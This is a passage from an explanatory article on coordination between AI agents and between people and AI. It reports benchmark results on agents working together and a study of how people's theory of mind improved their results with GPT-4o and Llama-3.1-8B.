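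Du and colleagues also gave existing rules to new agents who hadn't helped to write them. The agents' software passed 25% of the tests without the rules, 35% with the rules as text, and 41% with the rules enforced. So software that enforces rules can supply some of the commitment that reputation supplies among people, without any agent getting better at reading its partner.

Some agents can now also coordinate well with unfamiliar AI partners. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), only the most capable models matched or beat the best specialised methods in OvercookedV2 and the card game Yokai, and their results were mixed in Hanabi, a card game where players see everyone's cards except their own. *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests teams of simulated robots, found a similar gap between models. The average success rate fell from 49% with two robots to 43% with four, but the rate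 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model overall at 85%, stayed fairly steady.

### The person's theory of mind

A human partner can also make up for what the AI doesn't understand about her. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) studied how 667 people answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. People alone got 55.5% right. After adjusting for question difficulty, they estimate that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16, although Llama alone scored only 39%. People improved even on questions the AI couldn't answer alone.

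The study measured people's theory of mind, not the AI's. Language models scored each person's messages for signs that the writer was thinking about what the AI knew and adapting to it. People with higher scores did better with the AI, but the link was weaker and statistically uncertain when they worked alone. Skill at working with the AI correlated only moderately (0.34) with skill at working alone.

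It is uncertain how much the effect of theory of mind differs between working with the AI and working alone. With the AI, theory of mind had an estimated extra effect of 0.65 on the log odds of a correct answer, with a plausible range of 0.02 to 1.26. For people working alone, the estimate was 0.40, with a range of −0.16 to 0.99, so theory of mind may have helped a little there too.

Comparing people with themselves is more telling. When someone's messages showed more perspective-taking than was usual for that person, the AI's replies also tended to be better than usual. A fixed trait such as general experience with chatbots can't explain that. But a clear message may get a good reply whether or not its writer was thinking about what the AI knew, and Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge that their data can't separate the effects of clarity and perspective-taking. When they controlled for the length,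 effort and readability of the messages, the link between perspective-taking and reply quality became stronger.

They interpret the overall pattern as people adapting to the AI while the AI did little to adapt to them. They suggest training models to respond to what a user knows and thinks, rather than only to be more accurate on their own. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B are old models, and newer ones may already do more of this. If Ana asks where her strawberries are, any of these models could tell her they are on the balcony, but a better partner would tell her when she set off for the fridge, before she asked.
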